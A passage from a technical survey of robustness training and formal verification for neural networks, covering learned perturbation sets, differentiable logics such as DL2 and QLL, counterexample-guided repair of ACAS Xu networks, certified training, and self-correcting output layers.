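where c is the centre and b∘w multiplies b and w coordinate by coordinate. The columns of the matrix E are directions in which many pixels move together, and b sets how far each pixel can also move on its own. With b at zero, a single column with 0.1 in every entry reproduces the brightness segment exactly, as long as no pixel hits its limit. The images of a rotation lie on a curve, so any shape of this kind around them also contains blends of several rotated copies, and training has to deal with those as well.

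These results come from 2017 to 2020 and mostly from small networks, so the accuracies no longer reflect what image models can do. The difficulty with gradient search comes from the loss over a few parameters, and newer networks would need to be tested before anyone could assume the difficulty is gone.

### Learning the change from examples

A formula can rotate a picture, but there is no formula for adding realistic snow to one. Simple imitations, such as adding white dots, leave out the grey light, the covered road markings and the wet lens. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning T from pairs of images of the same scene before and after the change.

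They use a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder looks at a pair (x, x̃) and summarises the difference between the two images as a short vector z. The generator g receives x and z and tries to rebuild x̃. Training reduces the error of the rebuilt image and also keeps the vectors close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that typical changes have short vectors. Leaving out a rescaling step, the learned set for a new image x is

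S(x) = {g(x, z) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

PGD can search this set by taking gradient steps in z that increase the loss and projecting z back onto an ε-ball. This ball limits a vector of learned changes instead of pixels. Wong and Kolter applied the method to common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur and fog, and to photographs of rooms under different lighting.

The main practical obstacle is collecting pairs of images that show the same scene under different conditions. A camera on a tripod can record one room under many lamps, but nobody can photograph a busy street in sunshine and in snow with every car in the same place. Developers can produce the second image with software, but the generator then learns to imitate that software.

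Diffusion models produce much more convincing images of weather than the generators of 2020 did. They make an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. Searching through such a model takes a lot of computation because each gradient has to pass back through all of the steps. With 50 denoising steps, a ten-step search needs 500 forward and 500 backward passes through the image model for one training example. A search over the initial noise may also have as many coordinates as the image has pixels.

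Generating the snowy images once, before training starts, takes much less computation. But the images then don't depend on the current weights, so this is data augmentation rather than a search for the worst case. For rotations on CIFAR-10, searching for the worst case did about ten points better than augmentation.

### Measuring distance with a network

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, avoid listing the changes at all. They keep the ball but measure distance as

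d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖,

where φ(x) is the list of internal activations, suitably scaled, that an image classifier produces for x. Two images are close if the classifier processes them in a similar way. This measure agrees with people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. A network trained on such balls should then resist many kinds of small change, including some that its developers never thought of, and Laidlaw and colleagues reported improved resistance to several attacks that they had not used in training.

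The ball has no simple shape in pixel space, so projecting a point onto it requires a separate search. Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalize points outside the ball, as for a region with sloping limits, and correct the final point if it still lies outside. All the pixels can vary, so this search doesn't have the three-parameter problem.

The quality of the distance depends on the classifier used to compute it. The search may find images that a person would classify differently from the original but that barely change the activations, and training would then give them the original label, which is wrong. As with pixel balls, a radius large enough to include a 30-degree rotation or heavy snowfall could also include changes that alter the correct label.

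### When the generator is wrong

Even for a rotation, T includes choices unrelated to rotating, such as how to fill the empty corners. Engstrom and colleagues tested two fillings on CIFAR-10, black pixels and a mirror image of the picture's edge. The network's robustness depended on the filling, though a person would hardly regard it as part of the picture. A network trained with random transformations and black corners scored 59.9% under a grid attack that used black corners, but 40.6% when the attack used mirrored ones. Training with mirrored corners gave 54.0% on mirrored and 41.5% on black. Alternating between the two during training gave 57.0% on black and 52.6% on mirrored.

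A learned generator has many more such details, and it can be wrong in two ways. It may leave out real changes, so a generator trained on rain gives no protection against snow, even if a verifier proves the property for every z in the ball. It may also produce images that no longer show the original scene, for example by erasing a pedestrian in the fog. A search for high loss is likely to find these images, because the classifier will often disagree with the label copied from the original.

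A guarantee for real images needs an extra step. Suppose that for a real changed image x̃ there is some z in the ball with

‖g(x, z) − x̃‖ ≤ δ.

If the network gives the right answer at every generated image and everywhere within δ of it, then it is right at x̃. This combines the learned set with an ordinary pixel ball to account for the generator's errors. When the generator produces blurred images, δ has to be large, and the pixel ball may again include images whose meaning has changed.

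A developer can estimate statistically how often the condition holds for new images. If it holds for all of 1,000 pairs that were not used to train the generator, the developer can be 95% confident that it fails for at most about 0.3% of images from the same source. This bound does not apply to images from a different camera or a different city.

The yearly verification competition includes networks that contain a generator. In one benchmark from the 2026 round, run by Ladner and colleagues, a generator produces an image of the view from a car's camera with another vehicle ahead. It has five inputs: the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the distance from the image. The verifier has to show that for every input in a small box, the estimate stays within a slightly wider range around the distance given to the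 generator. The benchmark has eight versions of the combined network, with 500,000 to 68 million weights and images of up to 64 by 64 pixels.

Treating each pixel as a separate input would give the verifier thousands of inputs, so reducing them to five makes the problem much smaller. But the proof concerns two networks that were trained together. If the generator produces an image of a vehicle at 20 metres when given a distance of 30, and the discriminator estimates 30 from that image, the property still holds. The proof also covers only the surroundings that four numbers can express.

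Another benchmark tests a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, with an image generator in place of the camera. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier checks that the steering command stays close to that of a simple linear model. With the generator, a person can state the precondition in metres and degrees, which would be impossible in pixels. A proof applies to the real aircraft only to the extent that the camera's images resemble those the generator can produce.

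## Turning the required output into a loss

Cross-entropy trains a network to give the labelled class the highest score, so a property with any other postcondition needs its own loss. A differentiable logic is a set of rules for deriving that loss from a formula that states the property.

### Four kinds of robustness

Even for a small ball around a data point x₀, researchers use several postconditions. Casadio and colleagues compare four. Besides classification robustness and standard robustness, which limits the change in the output to δ, they consider two that must hold for every x within ε of x₀:

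- Strong classification robustness: the output for the correct class is at least η.
- Lipschitz robustness: ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖.

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = εL, because ‖x − x₀‖ is at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, the output at any point in the ball differs from the output at x₀ by at most 1. The converse is false, because standard robustness allows the output to change by the full δ between two almost identical inputs. A ReLU network always satisfies Lipschitz robustness for some L, but that L may be too large to be useful.

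Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the outputs are probabilities and the threshold η is above 0.5, because only one class can have a probability above one half. For unrestricted scores, neither property implies the other. With a threshold of 0.7, a correct class that scores 2 meets the threshold even if another class scores 3, and one that scores 0.5 misses it even if every other class scores 0.1. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) calls classification robustness the stronger property even though it applies the threshold to unrestricted scores.

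Standard robustness doesn't imply classification robustness, as in the earlier example where confidence fell from 51% to 49%. The converse is also false, because a rise from 51% to 91% keeps the class the same but violates standard robustness for any small δ.

To keep verification manageable, Casadio and colleagues used networks with only 30 hidden units. They trained these networks with DL2 losses for three of the four properties, then ran the verifier Marabou on 200 test images with ε = 0.1. The table gives the share of images for which Marabou proved each property.

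| Dataset | Property proved | Data only | Strong classification training | Standard training | Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Classification | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 34.0% |
| Clothing | Standard | 0.5% | 1.0% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Classification | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Traffic signs | Standard | 0% | 0% | 24.0% | 97.0% |

Marabou did not prove Lipschitz robustness for any image on any network. Casadio and colleagues conclude that training for a stronger property helps to prove a weaker one. The difference in tolerances probably also contributed. Standard training used δ = 10, while Lipschitz training used L = 10, which allowed a change of only 1 at the edge of the ball. Standard training with δ = 1 might have done just as well.

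The poor result for strong classification training may also come from the set-up. The threshold was 0.52, which makes sense for probabilities, but Marabou could not handle the layer that produces probabilities, so the networks output scores between −100 and 100. If training applied the threshold to those scores, it never required the correct class to score highest. The figures date from 2021, so they are weak evidence of what current verifiers can prove.

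Casadio and colleagues did not train for classification robustness through a loss because "the class with the highest score" has no useful gradient. But the same condition can be written as comparisons between that class's score and each of the others, joined by "and", as DL2's query language did in 2019. The remaining step is to turn comparisons, "and" and "or" into numbers.

### DL2's rules

Fischer and colleagues define the DL2 loss of a comparison as the amount by which it fails:

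loss(s ≤ t) = max(s − t, 0).

An equation s = t becomes "s ≤ t and t ≤ s", so its loss is |s − t|. A strict inequality adds a fixed penalty when the two sides are exactly equal. For formulas A and B, the connectives are

loss(A and B) = loss(A) + loss(B),

loss(A or B) = loss(A) × loss(B).

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are zero, and a product is zero if any factor is, so the loss is zero exactly when the formula holds. DL2 rewrites the formula until each "not" applies to a single comparison, then turns "not s ≤ t" into t < s, so it needs no separate rule for "not".

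If the sum and the product were swapped, the network would be trained to satisfy every alternative in an "or", and training on an "and" would stop as soon as one part held.

One of DL2's experiments relied heavily on "or". CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, has five classes for people: "baby", "boy", "girl", "man" and "woman". Fischer and colleagues required the total probability of these five to be either below a small ε or above 1 − ε, and did the same for 19 other groups of classes. With ε = 0.05 and a total of 0.4, the loss is 0.35 × 0.55 = 0.1925. Its derivative with respect to the total is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so gradient descent lowers the total towards the nearer permitted range. At a total of 0.5 the derivative is zero, so this loss does not push the total towards either range.

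Only a fifth of the training images had labels. Applying the constraint to unlabeled images, another three fifths of the training set, raised the share of test images that satisfied it from 74.8% to 90.9% and accuracy from 45.2% to 47.4%.

In another experiment, a formula replaced the labels entirely. The network had to predict each node's distance, in steps, from a starting node in a 15-node graph. The formula required the starting node to have distance 0, no distance to be negative, neighbours to differ by at most 1, and every other node to be exactly one step further than some neighbour. The last condition is a long "or". The network reached a mean squared error of 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the correct distances and 0.668 for always guessing 1. Neither experiment searched for inputs, so both tested only the loss.

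### One "or" in several logics

Property φ2 of ACAS Xu holds at an input if at least one turn scores higher than "clear of conflict". Suppose "clear of conflict" scores 1.0 and the four turns score 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The input is a counterexample because the turns score lower by 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the second turn's score by slightly more than 0.1 would be enough to satisfy the property.

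The most direct loss for "or" is the smallest gap, 0.1. DL2 instead multiplies the gaps, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0144. Adding them would give 1.8, and the sum would reach zero only if every turn scored at least as high as "clear of conflict". Since the system gives the advisory with the lowest score, using the sum would train the network to advise "clear of conflict", which φ2 doesn't require.

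With a fuzzy logic, training brings the formula's degree of truth closer to 1. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation*, give a rule that turns a comparison of positive numbers s ≤ t into the degree 1 − (s − t)/(s + t) when s is larger. The four comparisons in the example then have degrees of 0.82, 0.95, 0.57 and 0.33, although all four are false. Fuzzy logics combine these degrees in different ways:

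- Gödel logic takes the largest degree, 0.95.
- Product logic combines two degrees as a + b − ab, which gives 0.997 for all four.
- Łukasiewicz logic adds the degrees and cuts the result off at 1. The sum is 2.68, so the result is 1, which stands for full truth.

Under Łukasiewicz logic, the loss and its gradient are therefore zero at a counterexample, so training does nothing to remove it. Affeldt and colleagues call a logic sound if every formula it assigns the value for "true" is in fact true. Their computer-checked comparison lists Łukasiewicz logic and the related Yager logic as unsound, and Gödel and product logic as sound.

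Signal temporal logic (STL) was made for rules about quantities that change over time, such as "the robot reaches the shelf within ten seconds and never comes within a metre of the wall". It includes measures of how strongly a recorded signal satisfies a rule. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) uses such measures as rewards. After each run of a robot's task, an optimiser receives the score and chooses new parameters for the next run. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, designed a measure to speed up learning. Researchers who train networks on properties of single outputs use this measure's "and" and "or" but leave out the part about time.

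For a violated "or" with gaps aᵢ and smallest gap m, the STL loss is a weighted average of the gaps,

Σ aᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−ν(aᵢ − m)/m),

where a larger ν concentrates the weight on the smallest gap. With ν = 1, the example has a loss of 0.127.

Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), from 2026, uses smooth versions of the minimum and maximum. For two losses a and b,

a or b = −(1/p) ln(e^(−pa) + e^(−pb)),

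a and b = (1/p) ln(e^(pa) + e^(pb)).

The number p is the hardness, and as p grows the two formulas approach min(a, b) and max(a, b). A comparison s ≤ t has the loss s − t, without a cut-off at zero, so a satisfied comparison has a negative loss. At hardness 10, the example gives

−(1/10) ln(e⁻³ + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.087.

The losses have different scales, so their gradients are more informative than their sizes about which one trains better. Each of the last four columns below shows how much the loss rises per unit increase in that column's gap. Gradient descent narrows gaps with positive values and widens gaps with negative ones.

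| Loss for "or" | Value | Gap 0.3 | Gap 0.1 | Gap 0.6 | Gap 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DL2 | 0.0144 | 0.048 | 0.144 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| STL, ν = 1 | 0.127 | −0.086 | 1.699 | −0.022 | −0.005 |
| QLL, p = 10 | 0.087 | 0.118 | 0.875 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

With the minimum, only the closest turn receives a gradient, so if two gaps are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can switch the whole gradient from one turn to another. DL2 and QLL reduce all four gaps, with most of the gradient going to the closest turn. STL also concentrates the gradient on the closest turn, but it slightly increases the other gaps. For example, if the gap of 0.3 grows to 0.31, the loss falls from 0.1272 to 0.1263. This effect is probably part of the reason that STL's gradients differ from those of the exact maximum much more than QLL's do, as Flinkow and colleagues observe.

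DL2's product also depends strongly on the units. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies the smallest gap by ten but the product by 10,000, from 0.0144 to 144. With four gaps of 0.1, the product is only 0.0001 and each derivative is 0.001, so a counterexample that is close to satisfying all four alternatives gets almost no correction. Automatically balancing the data loss against the property loss can correct the overall scale, but not the relative weight of different counterexamples.

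### Why no logic has every desirable property

A good rule for "and" or "or" would ideally meet three conditions:

- It is idempotent: "A or A" has the same loss as A.
- It is associative: the placing of brackets in "A or B or C" makes no difference.
- It is shadow-lifting: progress on any part of the formula improves the result, so that one part never hides another from the gradient.

Varnai and Dimarogonas proved that no operation on two real numbers meets all three. The proof is short if shadow-lifting means that the result strictly increases with each of the two numbers, as Flinkow and colleagues define it. Write a ∘ b for the operation. Associativity and idempotence give

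a ∘ (a ∘ b) = (a ∘ a) ∘ b = a ∘ b.

The left side combines a with a ∘ b, the right side combines a with b, and the results are equal. Because the operation strictly increases in its second number, a ∘ b must equal b. The same argument from the other side shows that a ∘ b equals a. Then a = b for any two numbers, which is impossible.

Every logic therefore lacks at least one desirable property. The minimum is idempotent and associative but not shadow-lifting. DL2 is not idempotent, so repeating a condition in an "and" doubles its weight, and repeating it in an "or" squares its loss.

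STL isn't associative. With ν = 1, gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 have a loss of 0.113 if the program combines all three at once, but 0.124 if it combines the first two and then combines the result with the third. Two engineers who bracket the same rule differently would therefore train with different losses. STL also isn't always shadow-lifting by the strict definition above, because it has negative derivatives in the example, though its derivatives are all positive when the gaps are equal.

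Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, prove that STL's "and" approaches the exact minimum of its satisfaction scores as ν grows, so a high ν limits these effects. QLL is associative and shadow-lifting but is not idempotent, because the loss of "A or A" is lower than the loss of A by a fixed amount, (ln 2)/p.

### When a broken rule has a negative loss

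That fixed amount can reverse the sign of the loss. For n alternatives, QLL's "or" lies between the smallest gap minus (ln n)/p and the smallest gap itself. Suppose all four turns score 0.1 below "clear of conflict". At hardness 10, the loss is

0.1 − (ln 4)/10 = −0.039.

The loss here is negative, which normally means that the rule holds, even though every alternative fails. At hardness 1, four gaps of 1.3 would still give a negative loss.

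Training may continue to improve the output for this input, since each gap has a derivative of 0.25 and the loss has no cut-off at zero. The search is more likely to go wrong because it looks for the highest loss. A second input might have one turn that scores 0.03 above "clear of conflict" and three that score 0.8 below it. This input satisfies φ2 and has a loss of −0.030, so the search ranks it above the counterexample, which has a loss of −0.039. At hardness 50, the counterexample's loss is 0.072 and the search ranks the two inputs correctly.

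Flinkow and colleagues prove that a QLL loss of zero or less is equivalent to the formula being true, but only at infinite hardness, where the connectives are the exact minimum and maximum. They acknowledge as a limitation that they have not proven a bound relating the loss to satisfaction of the exact rule.

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* rejects the yes-or-no standard. It argues that DL2's guarantee is of little use because a loss is never exactly zero in practice. It instead proves that QLL's loss matches a graded notion of truth within the logic. The objection to DL2 is fair for a loss averaged over a dataset, but at a single input DL2's loss is exactly zero whenever the rule holds with some margin. An engineer with a strict safety rule also needs a yes-or-no answer, which a graded truth value of −0.039 does not give.

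Adding (ln n)/p to the loss of an "or" with n alternatives fixes this at a single input. The loss is then at least as large as the smallest gap, so a negative value guarantees that the rule holds there. The corrected "or" is idempotent (four gaps of 0.1 again give 0.1) and shadow-lifting, so by the impossibility result it can't be associative. Alternatively, a program can keep the uncorrected loss for its gradient and check the exact comparisons to decide whether an input is a counterexample. Neither remedy proves anything about inputs that the search didn't visit.

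QLL's "and" errs in the safe direction, because it is never smaller than the exact maximum. For classification robustness, it also leads back to the usual loss. Let y_c be the score of the correct class and yᵢ the score of class i. Flinkow and colleagues write the property as "y_c ≥ yᵢ for every class i", including c itself. At hardness 1 this becomes

ln Σᵢ e^(yᵢ − y_c),

which is exactly the cross-entropy. Ordinary PGD training is therefore QLL training at hardness 1 for this one formula. At other values of p, the loss is the cross-entropy of scores multiplied by p, divided by p.

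### A search needs a gradient where the rule holds

DL2's cut-off at zero causes a separate problem if the search and the weight update use the same loss. Under the earlier rule that the output must not exceed 1, DL2's loss is flat around an input with an output of 0.8, so a search that starts there can't move towards a violation. STL and QLL give a loss of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, which still rises with the output.

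Fischer and colleagues avoided this problem in their original method. Their search minimises the loss of the opposite statement, in this case that the output is greater than 1. That loss is 0.2 at the starting point and falls as the output rises. Only the weight update uses the rule's loss. The objective in the 2026 paper, as printed, uses the rule's loss for both the search and the weight update, so DL2's weak results there may partly reflect a search that differs from the original method's.

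A weak loss also distorts testing, because an attack that uses it misses violations. Flinkow and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with Gödel logic for classification robustness at ε = 0.2. Under an attack that used the same logic, 94.7% of test images kept the property. Under an attack that used the QLL loss, only 0.3% did, and the verifier proved the property for none of the images. The 94.7% was high because the attack was weak, as can happen when a network is trained and tested on single-step attacks.

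### How much QLL improves the proofs

Flinkow and colleagues compared the logics on small networks with two convolutional layers of four and eight channels. They trained each network five times for 100 epochs, with the same settings for every logic, and then ran Marabou on randomly selected test images with a limit of 30 seconds per image. Besides images of digits and clothing, they used 340 photographs of dice, each showing three faces. Opposite faces, such as 1 and 6, can't both be visible, so every photograph shows exactly one face from each opposite pair.

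The table gives the share of images for which the verifier proved the property, as a mean and standard deviation over the five runs. STL used ν = 5, and QLL used p = 5.

| Property | Images | ε | Data only | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class scores above a threshold | MNIST | 0.1 | 2.0 ± 1.9% | 24.2 ± 10.3% | 93.4 ± 9.4% | 93.4 ± 9.4% |
| Correct class scores above a threshold | Clothing | 0.2 | 0% | 15.2 ± 9.3% | 99.0 ± 1.0% | 99.0 ± 1.0% |
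| Correct class scores highest | MNIST | 0.2 | 0% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 0% | 46.0 ± 23.2% |
| Correct class scores highest | Clothing | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23.2 ± 9.6% |
| No confusion of clothes with footwear | Clothing | 0.1 | 19.0 ± 0.0% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 25.8 ± 11.9% | 87.2 ± 12.3% |
| Never both opposite faces | Dice | 4/255 | 12.4 ± 12.1% | 13.5 ± 16.2% | 73.5 ± 19.0% | 69.7 ± 17.4% |
| Exactly one of two opposite faces | Dice | 4/255 | 6.2 ± 6.2% | 3.2 ± 3.0% | 10.6 ± 9.1% | 14.7 ± 10.3% |

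Flinkow and colleagues claim that QLL gives substantially higher proved rates than any other logic on every property they tested. The table supports this for the two properties that compare the correct class with several others, but not for the threshold property, where the formula contains no "and" or "or" and the STL and QLL losses are identical. For opposite faces that must not appear together, the best STL and QLL settings also gave almost equal results, at 82.4 ± 18.9% and 82.9 ± 7.2%.

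For the threshold property, DL2's loss differs from the other two only in its cut-off, so comparing them isolates the cut-off's effect. However, the high rates are weak evidence of robustness, because a network can lift the correct class above any threshold by adding the same large number to all ten scores, which leaves the predicted class and the cross-entropy unchanged. A loss without a cut-off keeps falling as that number grows.

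For clothes and footwear, QLL's lead is too large to come from timeouts alone. The verifier ran out of time on 36.6% of images for DL2 and 12.0% for QLL. Even if the property held in all of DL2's unresolved cases, DL2 would average 67.6%, below the 87.2% proved for QLL. QLL's softest setting, hardness 1, did best, with 97.4% proved and a spread of about 2.5 points. This is some evidence against the explanation that QLL works because its connectives approximate the exact minimum and maximum, since they do that best at high hardness. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 87.4% to 84.4%.

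The results for classification robustness on MNIST vary so much that the averages can be misleading. DL2's standard deviation is twice its mean, which suggests that nearly all of its proofs came from one of the five networks. Flinkow and colleagues also left out an important baseline for QLL, ordinary PGD training. The data-only networks had no adversarial training, and PGD training might reach a rate similar to QLL's because QLL's loss for this property is a rescaled cross-entropy.

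The dice results matter most for rules such as φ2, because the other properties don't use "or". STL and QLL clearly beat DL2 when the network must not report two opposite faces, but when it must report exactly one, the rates stay low for every logic and the spreads overlap. With 68 test photographs, one image changes a rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative. Every experiment uses the ε-cube around each data point as the set of inputs and changes only the postcondition, so the results don't show how well QLL works when a rule covers a whole box of inputs and the search may never start near a violation.

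## Searching and proving over a large region

When a PGD search finds no violation, that is fairly good evidence that none exists in a small ball, but much weaker evidence in a large region. There, only a proof can rule out a narrow peak that every search missed. Proofs also get harder as the region grows, so training for a region property usually needs both search and proof.

### A lower and an upper limit on the worst violation

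Let C(θ, x) measure how badly the network violates the property at x, with positive values only at counterexamples. Let v* be its highest value in the region. If PGD ends at x′ and a method such as interval bounds gives the certified bound U, then

C(θ, x′) ≤ v* ≤ U.

If the left side is positive, x′ is a counterexample. If U is zero or less, the property holds everywhere in the region. Otherwise the property is neither proved nor disproved, and the gap doesn't show whether the search stopped below the maximum or the bound is too high.

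A network with two ReLU units shows how a bound can be too high. For x between 0 and 1, let its output be

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.2),

which rises from 0 to 0.2 and then stays there. Suppose the property requires an output of at most 0.3. The property holds, and PGD finds the true maximum of 0.2. Interval bounds combine the highest value of ReLU(x), which is 1, with the lowest value of ReLU(x − 0.2), which is 0, and give an upper bound of 1. These two values never occur at the same input. Splitting the region into equal pieces and bounding each one separately reduces the error.

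| Pieces | Width of each piece | Highest upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.2625 |

Sixteen pieces are enough to prove the property. With two or more pieces, the bound exceeds the true maximum by exactly the width of a piece, so wide regions have loose bounds.

Modern verifiers use a tighter method, linear bound propagation, which bounds each unit by linear formulas in the input instead of by constants. In the example, ReLU(x) equals x, and ReLU(x − 0.2) is at least x − 0.2, so the output is at most x − (x − 0.2) = 0.2. This bound is exact without splitting. In a deeper network, every unit that is zero at some inputs and positive at others adds error, which accumulates from layer to layer. A larger region usually contains more such units.

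### What restarts can and cannot mend

Restarting PGD from more random points helps if a reasonable share of the starting points leads to a violation. If that share is p, finding a violation with 95% probability takes about 3/p starts. In the earlier example with five inputs, p is 1/13,000, so each search would need about 39,000 starts.

The fraction p of random starts that lead to a violation isn't known in advance, and a search that finds no violation only puts an upper limit on p. If 5,000 random starts find none, an engineer can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.06%. The network may still violate the property at inputs that the search reaches from an even smaller fraction of starts.

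Restarts also don't correct faults in the search. They help little if the loss is flat around almost every starting point or if the program draws starting points only near the data, and they don't help at all if the loss is higher for an acceptable output than for a violation.

The weights change after every training step, so the program has to repeat the search each time. Ordinary PGD training uses each input it finds for a single update and then discards it. Keeping these counterexamples makes better use of each search.

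### The counterexample loop

A program can keep its counterexamples in a growing list:

1. Search the region for a counterexample.
2. Add it to the list, and train until the network satisfies the property at every input on the list.
3. Repeat until the search finds no new counterexample.

If the search is a falsifier such as PGD, the loop can end while the network still violates the property. If it is a verifier, the loop ends with a proof, unless the verifier runs out of time or step 2 fails.

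Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, studied whether the loop must end. They write step 2 as

minimise over θ: J(θ), subject to s(f(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where J is the ordinary loss, x₁ to x_N are the listed counterexamples, and s is a score that is non-negative exactly when the output satisfies the property. If step 2 always finds the true minimum and a verifier then finds no counterexample, the network has the lowest loss of all networks that satisfy the full property. A network with a lower loss would have to break one of the conditions on the list.

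For a linear model with a linear postcondition, Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop ends if the verifier always returns the worst counterexample. The violation is a linear function of the input, so it is highest at a corner of the region. Once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, the model satisfies the property there and the verifier cannot return that corner again. With five inputs, a box has 32 corners, so the loop ends after at most 32 corrections.

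The same argument works for a single ReLU unit and a box of inputs. As any one input increases, the unit's output never switches between rising and falling, so at least one corner of the box is always a worst input. In a network with several layers, the worst input can be anywhere in the region and can move whenever the weights change.

| Model | Inputs the property covers | Counterexample returned | Must the loop end? |
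|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Polytope | The worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU unit | Box | The worst, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded region | The worst | Unknown in 2023 |
| Neural network | Unbounded region | The worst | No |
| Any of these | Any of these | Any counterexample | No |

In a simplified version of their example for unbounded regions, the model has one weight θ and the input x may be any number. The property requires

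max(0, θ − x) + max(0, −θ) ≥ 1,

and training tries to keep max(0, −θ) as low as possible. With θ = 0, the input 0 is a counterexample. Raising θ to 1 corrects it at no cost, but then the input 1 is a counterexample. Raising θ to 2 moves the problem to the input 2, and so on forever. Yet θ = −1 satisfies the property for every x. Sensor readings have physical limits, so this result matters less for controllers than the open question about bounded regions.

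The last row of the table matters more in practice, because most verifiers stop at the first counterexample they find. Suppose θ must be at least as large as every x between 0 and 1, and training picks the smallest θ that satisfies the counterexamples found so far. A verifier might return 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on, approaching 1/2. Training raises θ to each of these values, so θ never exceeds 1/2, although the property requires it to reach 1. If the verifier had returned the worst counterexample, x = 1, the loop would have ended after one correction.

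A small margin also fixes this example. If each correction has to exceed the counterexample by 0.01, θ rises by more than 0.01 every time and reaches 1 within 100 corrections. The repair software that Boetius and colleagues used includes a margin of 0.0001, which may help explain why their experiments showed no sign of endless loops.

### Repairing ACAS Xu

Boetius and colleagues tested the loop on 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate property φ2. They trained on random inputs labelled by the original networks. To remove the counterexamples, the software added to the loss a penalty for each violation. Each repair had a three-hour limit.

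All 34 repairs succeeded when the verifier stopped at the first counterexample, but when it always looked for the worst one, 28 succeeded and the other six ran out of time. Finding the worst counterexample often meant fewer rounds, but each round took longer. Boetius and colleagues also compared the repaired networks with the originals on a large grid of inputs. After they removed the counterexamples, the networks gave the same advice on about 99.5% of the remaining inputs.

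They also tried PGD with ten random starts, but it generally failed to find counterexamples in these networks. The same search worked well on MNIST, where the task was to make a network robust in balls of radius 0.03 around groups of 25 images. Running PGD before the verifier was the fastest method in 70% of the 50 MNIST cases. PGD therefore succeeded in small balls with 784 inputs but failed in a large box with five, which suggests that the size of the region mattered more than the number of inputs.

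SpecAttack, a global optimisation method that searches more thoroughly than PGD, found the ACAS Xu counterexamples in about a tenth of the verifier's time. But its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and it gave no advantage on MNIST. PGD might also have succeeded on ACAS Xu with thousands of starts instead of ten.

### Training on the upper limit

Certified training reduces U directly, so it doesn't depend on finding a counterexample. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), short for abstraction refinement-guided training, applies this idea to region properties. It divides the region into boxes and computes bounds on the network's output for each one. A correctness loss, added to the ordinary loss, measures how far these bounds extend beyond the permitted outputs. During training, ART also splits boxes with a high loss into smaller ones, because smaller boxes have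 tighter bounds.

If the correctness loss reaches zero during training, that proves the property holds in every box, but the loss may never reach zero.

Certified training can also change a network that already satisfies the property. In the example with two ReLU units, the true maximum is 0.2 and the permitted maximum is 0.3, but the interval bound on the undivided region is 1. The correctness loss is therefore positive, and training changes the weights. Splitting the region into 16 pieces would reduce the loss to zero without changing any weights.

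### Correcting the output at run time

Training is unnecessary if a program can repair each output as the network produces it. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021) does this by adding a layer after the network. For each input, the layer checks which preconditions hold and whether the scores satisfy the matching postconditions. If they don't, the layer searches for an order of the scores that does, keeping the network's chosen answer if possible.

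In the earlier example for φ2, "clear of conflict" scores 1.0 and the four turns score 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Swapping the 1.0 and the 0.9 satisfies the property. The turn with 0.2 still has the lowest score, so the advice doesn't change.

The correction doesn't depend on the size of the network or the region, because the layer handles only the current input. It took 0.26 milliseconds for ACAS Xu and 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with about 24 million parameters. Leino and colleagues required the image classifier's five highest-scoring classes to belong to the same group, such as five kinds of people. The original network violated this rule on about 98% of inputs, and the layer removed every violation.

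The method only works for properties about the order of the scores. Nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties have this form, but φ1 limits the value of a score. The layer also can't enforce a general rule about pairs of inputs, because it doesn't have the network's output for the other input. If the rules for an input contradict each other, the layer gives no answer.

Leino and colleagues compared their method with ART on all 45 ACAS Xu networks and the nine properties about order. They measured accuracy on 5,000 random inputs per network, labelled by the original network.

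| Networks | Method | Networks that satisfy their properties | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 that violated a property | Original | 0 | 100% |
| | ART | 36 | 94.4% |
| | Self-correcting layer | 36 | 100% |
| 9 that violated none | Original | 9 | 100% |
| | ART | 9 | 94.3% |
| | Self-correcting layer | 9 | 100% |

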